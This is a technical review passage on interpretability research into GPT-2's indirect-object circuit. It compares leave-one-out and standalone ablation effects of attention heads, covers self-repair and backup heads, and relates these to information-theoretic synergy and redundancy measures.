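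After all eleven heads are gone, the network still prefers "Mary" by 1.27, about half the original margin. Other routes to the answer must therefore exist. Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads writes directly towards "Mary" and away from "John", which gives a clue to what they are:

| Heads | Intact network | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
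| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

Removing the name movers takes away their 2.52 contribution to the logit difference, but the logit difference falls by only 0.28. The backups offset 1.11 of the 2.52 and the other 133 heads offset 1.16, so about half of the compensation comes from heads that nobody had labelled as backups. As a group, these heads lowered the logit difference in the intact network and raised it after the removal.

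### The two effects of each head

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair uses the same sentence template with unrelated names, none of them repeated. These are the results for nine heads:

| Head | Role | Standalone effect | Leave-one-out effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
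| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
| L11H10 | negative name mover | −0.849 | −0.828 | +0.021 |

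L9H9 has the largest standalone effect of all 144 heads but ranks twelfth by leave-one-out effect. Its negative gap reflects redundancy rather than suppression, because the other heads preserve most of the behaviour without it. Replacing L9H9 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.29, while replacing all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68.

The standalone effect of 2.575 was measured with a saved activation that already contains "Mary". This is why it is much higher than the −0.05 in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, where L9H9 computed its own output.

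Removing the name mover L9H6 raises the logit difference by 0.473, which redundancy alone can't explain. The head ranks 142nd of 144 heads by leave-one-out effect. Later components may overcompensate for its loss, though the measurement doesn't identify which ones. The head's effect changes sign between the two contexts, so no increasing transformation of the logit difference can remove the interaction.

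The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads show the opposite pattern. Their standalone effects are close to zero, and almost all of their leave-one-out effect comes from interaction. Restoring these heads in the corrupted run brings back the signal that "John" occurs twice. But the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the signal can only change which unrelated name the name movers copy, and that does not affect the score.

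These heads also depend on the S-inhibition heads that receive their signal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of these earlier heads. In every pair, removing one head made the other matter less, which is the kind of sub-additive damage that a chain produces. The change was largest between L8H6 and L5H5, where removing L8H6 reduced the leave-one-out effect of L5H5 from 1.08 to 0.58.

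The choice of measurement therefore changes which heads appear to belong to the circuit. The top 26 heads by leave-one-out effect include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while the top 26 by standalone effect include only one of these, L5H5, in 19th place. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by standalone effect but between 15th and 128th by leave-one-out effect.

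The negative name movers have positive gaps, as the induction heads do, but here the sign means that the rest of the network reduces the harm these heads do. This is compatible with a result from Vaidvanathan and colleagues in which L8H6 appears to increase the harm done by L10H7, which halved from −1.25 to −0.62 when they removed L8H6. The gap compares the effect of the same two outputs of L10H7, clean and corrupted, in two surroundings. Removing L8H6 changes the output itself, because L10H7 comes later and recomputes it.

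### Why removing every head does less damage

Replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, because the other 118 heads reduce the logit difference once the circuit is gone. Replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result doesn't come from a few unusual prompts.

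That harm of 1.08 is more than a fifth of the damage from replacing the circuit, and it comes from heads outside the circuit rather than from losing the contribution of the circuit's own heads. The outside heads still process a prompt that mentions "John" twice, and they push the output towards that name.

The rest of the network makes up for most of the loss when only the name movers are removed, but the remaining heads add to the loss when the whole circuit is removed, which is the reverse of self-repair. Whether a group of heads compensates depends on what else has been removed, so removing only the name movers isn't enough to predict the effect of removing the S-inhibition heads as well.

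### Backups that barely respond to the name movers

Four of the eight backups resemble name movers, and all four have negative gaps. It would be natural to conclude that they are redundant with the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by measuring each backup's leave-one-out effect again after replacing all three name movers:

| Head | What it does | Gap | Leave-one-out effect, intact | Leave-one-out effect, name movers replaced |
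|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | resembles a name mover | −0.368 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| L10H1 | resembles a name mover | −0.146 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| L10H6 | resembles a name mover | −0.132 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| L9H0 | resembles a name mover | −0.100 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| L10H2 | writes both names | −0.074 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | writes "John" | +0.002 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L11H9 | writes both names | +0.015 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
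| L9H7 | writes against "John" | +0.181 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Three of the four lookalikes, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have about the same effect with or without the name movers. L10H2 is the clearest backup by this test, since its effect grows sixfold without the name movers, although its gap is small. L11H2 has a gap of almost zero, but it switches from harming the behaviour to helping it when the name movers are removed.

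A negative gap shows that another part of the network makes a head less useful, and for these three heads that part is apparently not the name movers. The negative name movers are plausible partners, because they write against "Mary" more strongly when other heads have written in favour of it. A lookalike that adds support for "Mary" would therefore increase their opposing output, which would reduce the lookalike's net effect. Nobody has yet tested this pair by pair.

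A near-zero interaction with the whole group can also hide cancellation within it. For L10H10, replacing L9H9 alone raises the leave-one-out effect by 0.050, but replacing all three name movers lowers it by 0.015. At least some of the interactions with the other two name movers must therefore lower the effect.

L9H0 and L9H7 can't show the most obvious kind of backup behaviour, which is to write more when the name movers' outputs are missing. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and two of the name movers are in layer 9 while the third is in layer 10, so L9H0 and L9H7 never receive the name movers' outputs at the position where they write the answer. Any interaction must arise later, when other components process the combined output.

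These results look inconsistent with the strong joint redundancy that Gong and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Gong and colleagues | Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | zero | activation from a prompt with unrelated names |
| Prompts | 96 for each of four random seeds | 1,000 pairs |
| Summed effects of the eight backups, intact | about 0.37 | 0.45 |
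| Summed effects, name movers removed | about 0.82 | 1.51 |

The replacement values matter because a name mover set to zero writes nothing, while one given its corrupted activation writes the wrong name, which later heads can respond to. In both experiments, the backups still matter more as a group once the name movers are replaced. In the second experiment, L10H2 and L11H2 account for four fifths of the increase, so the group's effect can be large even when several of its members barely respond.

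The studies' results can differ more for individual heads, because Gong and colleagues rank backups by the size of a change across the whole vocabulary. L10H2 and L11H9 write both names, so part of their output cancels in the logit difference but still counts in that ranking. A proper comparison would require testing both replacement values on the same prompts with the same score. For the eight backups, this takes only 18 conditions per replacement value, because the network with and without the name movers would each be tested with all backups present and with each backup removed in turn.

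In another GPT-2 circuit, all the interactions kept their signs when the replacement outputs came from a single corrupted prompt instead of averages. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the network should continue with a number above 32. Replacing the outputs of MLP layers 1 and 2 with averages reduced performance by 0.374 and 0.517 separately but by 1.107 together, so the layers partly compensate for each other. Replacing MLP layer 0 together with layer 1, 2 or 3 had a smaller effect than the sum of the separate effects, as expected if the later layers depend on layer 0.

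### From the Hydra effect to anti-erasure neurons

Researchers call this partial recovery self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

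On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared how much each layer's own output raises the logit of the most likely next token with how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. Replacing a layer's output also disrupts the layers that depend on it, so the fall should be at least as large as the rise, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, the output of attention layer 20 favoured the token far more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. The second response came from late MLP layers, which push down the most likely token in the intact model. The paper calls this erasure, and it was weaker when an attention layer that supported the token was missing.

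For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The attention layers' response was more important after removals in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the recovery came from reduced erasure. Because reduced erasure also raises the logit, recovery doesn't require another component to take over the missing one's function.

It is unclear why a network should have this property, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate the loss.

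*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) later examined individual heads. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), that study attributed self-repair partly to normalisation and partly to a sparse set of "anti-erasure" neurons. When removing a head shrinks the residual stream, normalisation scales up everything that remains. The anti-erasure neurons sit in late MLP layers and oppose an earlier head, but do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

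Normalisation seems to be a minor cause in the cases researchers have checked since. It explains little of the growth Gong and colleagues found in the IOI backups. In a different task and in larger models, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, the later components always respond to an earlier component's signal, roughly in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on when that component fails. On this account, ablation only reveals the response by changing the signal's strength.

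To test this, they vary the signal gradually. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let a be a component's activation on the prompt under study and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference is Δ = a′ − a. If a researcher sets the activation to some value v, the dose is

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is +1 when the activation keeps its clean value, 0 at the midpoint, where it carries no information about which of the two answers is right, and −1 when it takes the partner's value. Every ablation method corresponds to some dose, but the researcher usually doesn't know which. The following invented activations show what setting v = 0 does:

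| Activation on this prompt | Activation on the partner prompt | Dose of zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | +2 |

In the top row, zero ablation removes the signal, as intended. In the middle row, it overshoots the partner's value, so the network receives an exaggerated signal for the opposite answer. In the bottom row, it strengthens the original signal. Mean ablation has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its dose is close to 0 for L9H9 on the median pair of IOI prompts, but for L9H6 it falls outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs.

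The proposed law concerns a later unit r, which may be a neuron, a head or a direction in the weights. Its contribution E is the drop in the score when r takes the value it has on the partner prompt, which makes E a leave-one-out effect measured while the earlier component is at dose λ. The law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution at the midpoint, and the slope γ measures how it depends on the earlier component's signal. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning that it contributes more as the signal weakens, and a relay if its slope is positive. Switching the signal from its clean value to the partner's value changes the contribution by −2γ, so a counterweight produces the same super-additive damage as a backup.

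For example, one neuron in Gemma 2 9B has a slope of −0.73 and an average midpoint contribution of −0.22. In the clean network it contributes −0.22 − 0.73 = −0.95, so it opposes the correct answer. At λ = −1 it contributes −0.22 + 0.73 = +0.51, so it supports the correct answer. A researcher who compared only these two states could easily conclude that the neuron had switched roles in response to damage.

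In the main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers used these as the earlier component and tested 81 later units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. That ratio may differ for other units, since these were chosen by the words they favour or suppress.

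The count of 68 is based on whether the slope differs reliably from zero, which could also be true of a curved response. The evidence for a straight line comes from fitting one to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measuring the response at +½ and −½. The line explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. A quadratic curve predicted the same points considerably better, so the response is only approximately linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

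For the IOI task, they varied L9H6 and L9H9 together on 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. Ten of the heads they studied lie in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven follow the law, and all seven have negative slopes:

| Head | Label in the paper | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
| L11H2 | backup | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | backup | −0.084 |
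| L11H6 | backup | −0.058 |
| L10H0 | name mover | −0.055 |
| L11H9 | backup | −0.018 |
| L10H10 | backup | −0.018 |

L11H6 is labeled a backup here but isn't among the eight documented ones. Of the other three heads, L10H1 and L10H6 have slopes too small to distinguish from zero. L11H10's response is curved but becomes nearly straight when L10H7 moves together with the name movers. This suggests that L11H10 responds to the name movers largely through L10H7.

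The ordering agrees well with the measurements in which unrelated names replaced the originals. In both experiments, L11H2 and L10H2 respond most among the documented backups, while L10H10 and L10H1 barely respond. Because the experiments used different prompts and different sets of name movers, this agreement makes it less likely that the weak response of the lookalikes is an artifact of one method.

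The experiment by Gong and colleagues also fits a gradual response. They reduced the name movers' outputs to zero in four equal steps, and the average effect of removing a backup rose by almost the same amount at each step, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

However, averages can't rule out a switch. Suppose a head switches on abruptly, but its threshold varies evenly between prompts, from a slight weakening of the signal to its complete loss. Its average response would then be a straight line. Both studies fitted or reported averages over many prompts, so they show only that the response is gradual on average. Distinguishing a switch from a gradual response requires plotting the response against the dose for individual prompts.

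The IOI result also depends on some details of the fit. If the clean dose is left out, two of the later heads fail the test, and one head that the name movers can't reach passes it. Under the reference convention used for the true/false task, all ten later heads pass. The study covers only one answer position in each task, so it doesn't show whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

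### Function or negative interaction

"Backup" can mean that a head does another head's job when the other fails, or only that its leave-one-out effect rises when another head is missing, which is a negative interaction between the two. Ahmad and colleagues favour something close to the second meaning, because they see the rise as the release of an existing opposition.

Their argument is strongest for L10H7. Earlier work had shown that this head suppresses whatever token the network is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the name movers are missing. Its leave-one-out effect rises from −1.25 to +0.27 when unrelated names replace the name movers' contributions to the output. Most of that rise, 1.25 out of 1.52, comes from the head no longer doing harm, so calling it a backup would wrongly imply that its job is to take over from the name movers.

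The argument is weaker for L10H2, whose leave-one-out effect rises from 0.05 in the intact network to 0.31. The effect was already slightly positive, so there was no net harm to remove and the whole increase is additional help. The name mover L10H0 also has a negative slope, although it helps in the intact network. A negative slope shows that a head contributes more when the signal weakens, but it doesn't show that the head previously opposed the correct answer. The rise for L11H2 combines 0.36 of lost harm with 0.24 of new help.

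A linear response doesn't rule out a backup function. A heater that turns up smoothly as the room cools still replaces the lost heat, although it has no emergency mode. L10H2 is a backup in the sense that matters for whether the network will keep working without the name movers, because it then supplies part of what they supplied. The same measurement isn't enough to show whether training produced a separate emergency mechanism, and the gradual average response is some evidence against one.

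A backup head must also perform the name movers' function. Gong and colleagues' head L10H6 comes closest to the original idea of a backup. It attends strongly to "Mary" in the intact network, and its direct contribution to the logit difference grows from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. L9H0 also attends to the correct name, as a name mover does, but its effect doesn't grow, so it doesn't behave as a backup. L10H7's leave-one-out effect rises by more than those of all eight documented backups combined, but it writes against the name that the name movers promote.

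## Synergy in activations versus synergy in effects

In information theory, synergy and redundancy describe what the values of several variables reveal about a target, and researchers can measure them without intervening. Several heads in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and copy it as the name movers do, yet their effects hardly change when the name movers are removed. These heads could still be redundant with the name movers in the information-theoretic sense, because their outputs carry much the same information about the answer. A pair of components can also be redundant in this sense and synergistic in the causal one.

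### Partial information decomposition

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. Partial information decomposition, or PID, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources hold about a target into four parts. As Riedl and Rosas (2026) set it out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, either source can supply the redundant part, only one source can supply each unique part, and the synergistic part requires both sources together:

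I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Two copies of one bit give the pure case of redundancy. Exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, gives the pure case of synergy:

| Sources and target | Bits from X₁ | Bits from X₂ | Bits from both | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
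| two copies of a fair bit; the target is that bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| two independent fair bits; the target is their XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same gap can be computed with v(S) as the information about the target in the sources S. The leave-one-out effect of X₁ is then unique₁ + synergistic, and its standalone effect is unique₁ + redundant. Subtracting the second from the first gives synergistic − redundant, which is −1 for the copies and +1 for XOR. Here v is measured by observing the sources, whereas for effects it is measured by replacing them.

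Measuring the two parts separately requires a further assumption, because there are three equations for four unknowns. A common choice sets the redundant part to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). If the sources are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them, this rule gives the odd result of 1 redundant and 1 synergistic bit, although each source seems to hold 1 unique bit. If the target is instead the AND of the two bits, the rule gives 0.5 bits of synergy, while another measure that Riedl and Rosas work through gives 0.31.

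All of these measures give the same result for OR as for AND, because swapping the labels 0 and 1 on both inputs and the output turns one gate into the other, and information doesn't depend on labels. The causal gap was +1 for AND and −1 for OR because it is measured from a reference state, in which both components are replaced, whereas PID has no reference state.

### The same activations in four networks

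Suppose components A and B both output a copy of the same bit, which is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. Four networks combine the copies differently. These are the effects of A on a prompt where the bit is 1, with 0 as the replacement value:

| Network's output | Standalone effect | Leave-one-out effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (A + B)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A × B | 0 | 1 | +1 |
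| the larger of A and B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In all four networks, A and B hold 1 bit of redundant information, and the output equals that bit on every prompt. The first network never uses B, so B can't replace A. The third multiplies A by B, so it needs both. Recording more activations would never distinguish the four networks, because their outputs differ only when A and B differ, which happens only under intervention. The gap between leave-one-out and standalone effects therefore describes states that a network may never enter without intervention.

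Information measures can also show synergy when the gap is zero. Let A and B be independent fair bits and let the output be A + B. The gap is zero, but each bit alone carries 0.5 bits of information about the output and the two together carry 1.5. Synergy minus redundancy is therefore 0.5 bits, so synergy is at least 0.5 bits as long as redundancy isn't negative. The excess comes from the logarithm in the definition of information. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues, 2025) avoids this distortion by measuring explained variance instead. On that scale, each bit explains half of the variance in the sum.

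Synergy in a group of three doesn't imply a three-way interaction either. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*, give the example of three spins (variables with two values), each of which tends to differ from the other two. With only two values, at least one pair has to match. If the six arrangements with exactly one matching pair are equally likely, the total dependence among the spins is 0.42 bits, but the three pairwise dependences add up to only 0.25 bits. The rules that produce this pattern involve only pairs. *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) likewise finds synergistic information in systems that have only pairwise interactions.

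### The synergistic core of language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied information decomposition to attention heads in four steps:

1. They had each model write a 100-token response to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting grammar to writing dialogue.
2. At every token, they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector, which gave one series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
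3. For each pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the two current lengths hold about the two next ones. They counted as synergy only the information that was synergistic at both moments, and as redundancy only the information that was redundant at both.
4. They averaged these values over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

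Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. The pattern held in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and also in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the components were experts (subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens). In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

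The target in this calculation is the pair's own next state, not the model's answer. Length also ignores direction, so a head that writes "Mary" at one token and "John" at the next with equal strength appears not to change. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification. Subtracting ranks also means that some heads must rank as the most synergistic even if redundancy exceeds synergy in every pair. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by subtracting the average amounts instead, but its scores still describe activations.

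Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the ranking matters for behaviour by ablating heads in order, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' next-token probabilities more than ablating heads in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced it least. In a third experiment, they trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half gave better results than training a random or redundant half, but with supervised training the choice of heads made no significant difference.

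These experiments test how important a group of heads is, not whether the heads interact. Removing ten heads that each cause 0.1 damage on their own will do more harm than removing ten that each cause 0.02, even if no head affects any other. A test for interaction would also need to measure the damage from removing each head separately. If the heads are synergistic, the sum of these separate damages should be larger than the joint damage. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would also show whether the ranking predicts anything beyond what a head's depth does.

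Substitution among the redundant heads can't easily explain why disturbing them does little damage. The paper attributes this to the robustness that redundancy provides, but disturbing a quarter of the heads together should also disrupt many of the substitutes. Either those heads matter little for mathematics, or their substitutes are elsewhere in the network.

Rosas, a co-author of the core study, and Riedl give a related warning that synergy in observations is not synergy under intervention. They list the head ablations as causal evidence, which is fair for the claim that the core matters. Observed synergy can also rule out some explanations. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a result that variables can show redundancy but not synergy if they don't interact and only follow a single shared Gaussian influence with the same time profile. Finding synergy therefore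 means that such an influence is not the full explanation.

A head can be called "redundant" even if no other head can do the same work. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, calls a head "causally redundant" if replacing its output barely changes the output of its attention layer. It calls a head "information redundant" if adding image or text tokens barely changes the head's information content.

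### When correlated inputs look replaceable

Statisticians have their own leave-one-out test, which measures how much worse the best predictor becomes without one input feature. The result is the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score. Here v(S) is the amount of variance in the target that the best predictor can explain using only the features in S. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, split the score into three parts:

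LOCO score = standalone effect + interaction part + dependence part

The interaction and dependence parts add up to the gap. To separate them, König and colleagues fit the best predictor that is a sum of two functions, one of the chosen feature and one of the other features. The interaction part is the variance that the full predictor explains beyond this additive one. The dependence part comes from correlation between the two terms of the sum.

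Their examples predict a student's exam points from two yes-or-no features. X₁ is whether the student did the homework. X₂ is whether the student studied for ten hours in the first and third rows, and whether the student attended a review session in the second:

| Rule for the points | How often X₁ and X₂ match | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Interaction part | Dependence part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
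| 4X₁ + 4X₂ | 75% | 9 | 9 | 12 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 4X₁ + 2X₂ | 25% | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 8(X₁ OR X₂) − 1 | 75% | 9 | 9 | 15 | +3 | −6 | −3 |

In the first row, homework has a standalone effect of 9 but a LOCO score of only 12 − 9 = 3. It looks largely replaceable, even though the rule just adds points, because you can often guess from a student's study time whether they did the homework. In the second row, correlation creates apparent synergy. The review session adds 2 points, but the students who attend have usually skipped the homework, so attendance alone predicts nothing. In the third row, "interaction" has a different meaning. The interaction part is a variance and can't be negative, so even an OR rule gets a positive value.

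The two parts can also cancel. König and colleagues construct a target with a strong product term and correlated features. Every v(S), as a share of the total variance, is the same for this target as for a plain sum of two independent features. We can't distinguish the two cases even with the scores of all subsets, so the method needs the additive predictor. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues count both sources of synergy together. They define unique, redundant and synergistic parts by the rule that *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* applies to attention heads, but they calculate these parts from prediction errors.

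Correlation doesn't create a gap in the same way when a researcher overwrites components of a fixed network. Suppose a network computes 4X₁ + 4X₂ from two internal components, and both are 1 on the current prompt. With a replacement value of 0, each component's standalone and leave-one-out effects are both 4, however strongly the components are correlated across prompts, because overwriting one leaves the other unchanged. The LOCO score, by contrast, allows a new predictor when a feature is removed. Without the homework feature, the best predictor raises the weight on study time from 4 to 6, since studying is also a sign of having done the homework, whereas a fixed network would keep the weight at 4.

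The dependence part does carry over when researchers train a new predictor on recorded activations, or when they delete a component and then retrain the network. It can also carry over through the replacement value. If the replacement for one component comes from prompts on which the other component has its current value, the replacement usually matches the original value. In the example, averaging over such replacements gives a standalone effect of 3, a leave-one-out effect of 1 and a gap of −2.

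The choice of score can have the same result. Suppose a researcher replaces components with their averages and measures the squared error of the output over all prompts. Replacing either component alone causes an error of 4. Replacing both causes an error of 12 rather than 8, because the two errors usually have the same sign. The gap is then −4, even though the network only adds the components' contributions. Measuring the gap in the output itself, with replacement values that don't depend on the other component, avoids both problems.

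### Jansma's decomposition of effects

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, keeps the categories of PID but applies them to interventions. Jansma argues that a measure of causation has to be interventional, because observed probabilities alone don't determine what an intervention would do. The quantity to decompose is the causal power of a set of variables, M(S), which is the largest difference in the expected output between any two settings of the variables in S. For two variables,

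redundant = the smaller of M(1) and M(2)

synergistic = M(12) − the larger of M(1) and M(2)

A variable's unique part is the causal power it has beyond the other's. As in PID, the gap M(12) − M(1) − M(2) equals the synergistic part minus the redundant part.

In Jansma's logic gates, the split between redundancy and synergy depends on the background. If each input of an OR gate is 1 with probability p, switching one input from 0 to 1 raises the expected output by 1 − p, and switching both raises it by 1. The redundant part is therefore 1 − p and the synergistic part is p. For an AND gate, the two are reversed. When p is 0, OR is purely redundant and AND is purely synergistic, as in the tables that define the pure cases. When p is 1/2, both gates are half redundant and half synergistic, and PID likewise fails to separate them for fair bits.

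Jansma also applied the method to a language model that rates the sentiment of text. The intervention appends one or two words to a phrase such as "this movie is", and the effect is the change in the model's positivity score. Because effects can now be negative, the redundant part becomes the strongest effect, with its sign, that both words can achieve alone. The following numbers are invented, but they show the pattern Jansma found across 25 base sentences:

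| Words added | First word alone | "bad" alone | Both | Redundant | Unique to "bad" | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horribly bad" | −4 | −4 | −4.5 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "really bad" | 0 | −4 | −4.5 | 0 | −4 | −0.5 |
| "not bad" | −2 | −4 | +3 | −2 | −2 | +7 |

"Not" and "bad" each lower the score alone, so they share a negative effect, but together they raise it. The gap for "not bad" is 3 + 2 + 4 = +9, which is the synergy (+7) minus the redundancy (−2). The decomposition separates these two terms using the same four scores as the gap.

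That separation depends on the rule for redundancy, which Jansma describes as deliberately simple. For the network that outputs (A + B)/2, each component has a causal power of 0.5 and the pair has a causal power of 1. Because the rule counts equal amounts of effect as shared effect, it gives 0.5 of redundancy and 0.5 of synergy, even though the contributions simply add and the gap is zero. The number of parts also grows from 4 for two variables to 18 for three and 166 for four, and Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables. The IOI circuit would exceed that limit even if each of its seven groups of heads were treated as one component.
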